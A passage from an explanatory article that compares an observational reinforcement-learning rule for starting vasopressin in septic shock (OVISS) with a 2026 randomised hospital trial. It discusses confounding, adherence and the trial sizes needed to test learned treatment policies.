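The mortality result was also sensitive to design choices. With a discount of 0.95 instead of 0.99, the odds ratio was 0.91 (interval 0.79–1.11). With two-hour time steps or equal weights for the parts of the reward, the association was no longer statistically significant. In the Pennsylvania data, adding information about the hospital and ICU gave an odds ratio of 0.87 (0.75–1.01). The rule may still be useful, since smaller effects are harder to detect, but a hospital would want a benefit that doesn't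 depend on the length of the time step.

### A randomised trial of the starting dose

In October 2026, Ithan Peltan of Intermountain Medical Center and colleagues published a randomised trial of vasopressin timing in 3,959 patients with septic shock, as HealthDay (2026) reported. One strategy recommended starting vasopressin when the total dose of other vasopressors reached the equivalent of 0.1 µg/kg/min of norepinephrine, and the other recommended starting it at 0.4 µg/kg/min.

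The trial randomised hospitals, not individual patients. According to PRECIS-2's *Vasopressin for Septic Shock Pragmatic (VASSPR) Trial*, an entry in a collection of trial designs, 13 hospitals alternated between the two strategies every month. Clinicians could still depart from the assigned strategy for any patient, which makes the trial a realistic test of a hospital recommendation but weakens the contrast between the groups.

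The strategies changed practice. Among the patients whose care they were most likely to affect, 68.0% received vasopressin under the lower threshold and 42.7% under the higher one. But 28-day mortality was 31.8% and 33.0%, respectively, and HealthDay reported that the lower threshold did not reduce it.

| | OVISS | Randomised trial |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | Care that agreed with the learned rule against care that differed | Starting threshold of 0.1 against 0.4 µg/kg/min |
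| Given vasopressin | 87% under the rule, 31% in practice | 68.0% against 42.7% |
| Median dose of other vasopressors before starting (µg/kg/min) | 0.20 under the rule, 0.37 in practice | 0.14 against 0.34 |
| Mortality | Adjusted odds ratio 0.81 (0.73–0.91) | 31.8% against 33.0% at 28 days |

HealthDay gives no confidence interval for the difference in mortality. If the 3,959 patients were independent and evenly split between the two groups, the 95% interval would run roughly from 4.1 percentage points fewer deaths with the lower threshold to 1.7 points more. The corresponding odds ratio is 0.95, with an interval from 0.83 to 1.08. Allowing for similarities between patients in the same hospital would probably widen the interval, as would analyzing only some of the patients.

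Infosalus' *administrar antes un medicamento para el choque séptico no mejora la supervivencia* quotes Peltan as saying that it is safe to wait and see whether a patient gets worse before starting vasopressin. The rough interval is compatible with that, but also with four more deaths per 100 patients when clinicians wait, so the trial doesn't prove that timing makes no difference.

### Why the two studies may differ

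The trial did not test the learned rule. OVISS uses the time since shock began, the SOFA score, the norepinephrine dose and lactate, while the trial's thresholds use only the vasopressor dose. A rule that selects the patients who would benefit could help even if earlier treatment doesn't help on average. However, OVISS recommends vasopressin for 87% of patients, which leaves little room for selection. Most of its benefit would have to come from treating more patients or starting at a better time, which is closer to what the trial tested.

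Partial adherence could also hide a real effect. At a mortality of 33%, an odds ratio of 0.81 would lower mortality by 4.5 points, to 28.5%. If this applied only to the extra 25% of patients who received vasopressin under the lower threshold, the two strategies would differ by 1.1 points, close to the observed 1.2. If it applied to all 68% who received vasopressin, assuming that starting earlier also helps, the difference would be 3.1 points. The rough interval includes both values. Detecting a difference of 1.1 points would take about 28,000 patients per group.

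That calculation takes the OVISS odds ratio at face value, which is generous. Kalimouttou and colleagues calculated an *E-value* of 1.46, meaning that a hidden factor could produce the association if it made both agreement with the rule and survival about 1.46 times as likely. By the same formula, a risk ratio of 1.27 for each would be enough to bring the confidence interval to 1, making the association no longer statistically significant.

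The article describes this factor as one that increases both agreement with the rule and mortality, which would make the rule look worse than it is. A factor that increases agreement but lowers mortality, such as close attention from an experienced team, is the worrying kind because it would make the rule look better than it is. Kalimouttou and colleagues themselves suggest that earlier vasopressin may reflect more vigilant monitoring. Their model also leaves out the source of the infection and how soon clinicians controlled it, both of which could influence treatment and survival.

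They checked for such bias with two tests that should show no effect if there were no bias. One measured the association between agreement with the rule and dying in an odd- rather than even-numbered hour. The odds ratio was not significant, at 1.17 (0.94–1.44). But a factor that improves survival is unlikely to affect whether patients die in odd or even hours, so this test could easily miss the bias it causes.

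Smaller studies show how easily adherence to a protocol can be confounded with severity of illness. *Real-World Adherence to Vasopressin Use in Septic Shock* (de Nadal, 2026) reports on 155 patients in a hospital whose protocol was to start vasopressin when norepinephrine reached 0.25 µg/kg/min, and not before. Mortality was 30.6% when clinicians followed the protocol and 52.6% when they did not. After adjustment for severity, not following the protocol was still associated with higher odds of death (odds ratio 2.27, interval 1.08 to 4.85).

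The study's percentages imply that 63 of the 98 patients treated according to the protocol never received vasopressin. Under the protocol's definition, their norepinephrine dose stayed below the threshold, so they were probably less ill to begin with. De Nadal warns that confounding and time-dependent bias may remain after adjustment.

*When to Press on Vasopressin in Septic Shock Patients*, from the Society of Critical Care Medicine, describes another set of patients in whom the time from shock onset to vasopressin was not significantly associated with mortality after adjustment for severity. Patients who started vasopressin at a norepinephrine-equivalent dose of 28 µg/min had nearly twice the odds of death of those who started at 9 µg/min. This difference does not establish that starting at a lower dose saves lives, because patients who need 28 µg/min are already sicker.

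An earlier trial, VASST, offers some support for the learned rule. It randomised 778 patients to vasopressin or norepinephrine (Russell, 2008). Mortality at 28 days was 35.4% with vasopressin and 39.3% with norepinephrine, a non-significant difference. Among less severely ill patients, it was 26.5% and 35.7% (P = 0.05). Kalimouttou and colleagues cite this subgroup because their rule starts vasopressin when patients are less ill. But the test of whether the effect differed by severity gave P = 0.10, and the new trial, which did start vasopressin at lower doses, found no clear benefit.

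The kidney results also differ, though less than they appear to. OVISS linked agreement with the rule to less than half the odds of kidney replacement therapy, while patients in both arms of the trial had a median of 29 days without it. If most patients never need the therapy, the median stays the same even when one strategy reduces the number who do. The trial would contradict OVISS on this point only if similar shares of patients in the two arms needed the therapy.

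Low adherence, chance and the difference between a fixed threshold and a learned rule could each explain part of the gap. Confounding probably explains some of it too, because even a weak hidden factor could account for the association, which also shrinks under other design choices. The trial provides no evidence that earlier, more frequent use of vasopressin reduces deaths as much as an odds ratio of 0.81 suggests.

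### Testing a learned policy at the bedside

Kalimouttou and colleagues say that bedside use of their rule would require randomised trials. If the rule lowered mortality from 33% to 28.5%, a trial would need about 1,650 patients per group, assuming that everyone in one group was treated according to the rule and everyone in the other received usual care. If the rule changed care for only half the patients, the difference in mortality would halve and the trial would need about 6,700 patients per group. A learned policy that stays close to usual practice is easier to evaluate on records but harder to evaluate in a trial, because it changes few decisions.

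Hospitals may be able to run such trials through their existing software. FindATrial's *Early versus standard timing of vasopressin for adults with septic shock* describes a pilot at the Cleveland Clinic with an estimated 300 patients. Decision support in the electronic health record randomises patients to early or standard vasopressin, with the timing based on their norepinephrine dose. The main aim is to show that the software can produce two groups that start vasopressin at different norepinephrine doses. This pilot doesn't test a learned policy, but a similar one could. It would also show whether clinicians follow the recommendations often enough to justify a larger trial.

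Before any patient is involved, studies can also measure whether clinicians would follow a policy's advice. In the small pilot of the AI Clinician, consultants said which doses they would accept. Such studies don't show whether patients would do better if clinicians followed the advice.

Some systems have been tested with patients outside intensive care. Kalimouttou and colleagues cite an insulin-dosing system for diabetes with both simulated and clinical results, and REINFORCE, a trial of personalised messages about taking medication. A poorly chosen message does far less harm than a wrong vasopressor dose, so researchers can let a messaging system learn from patients' responses.
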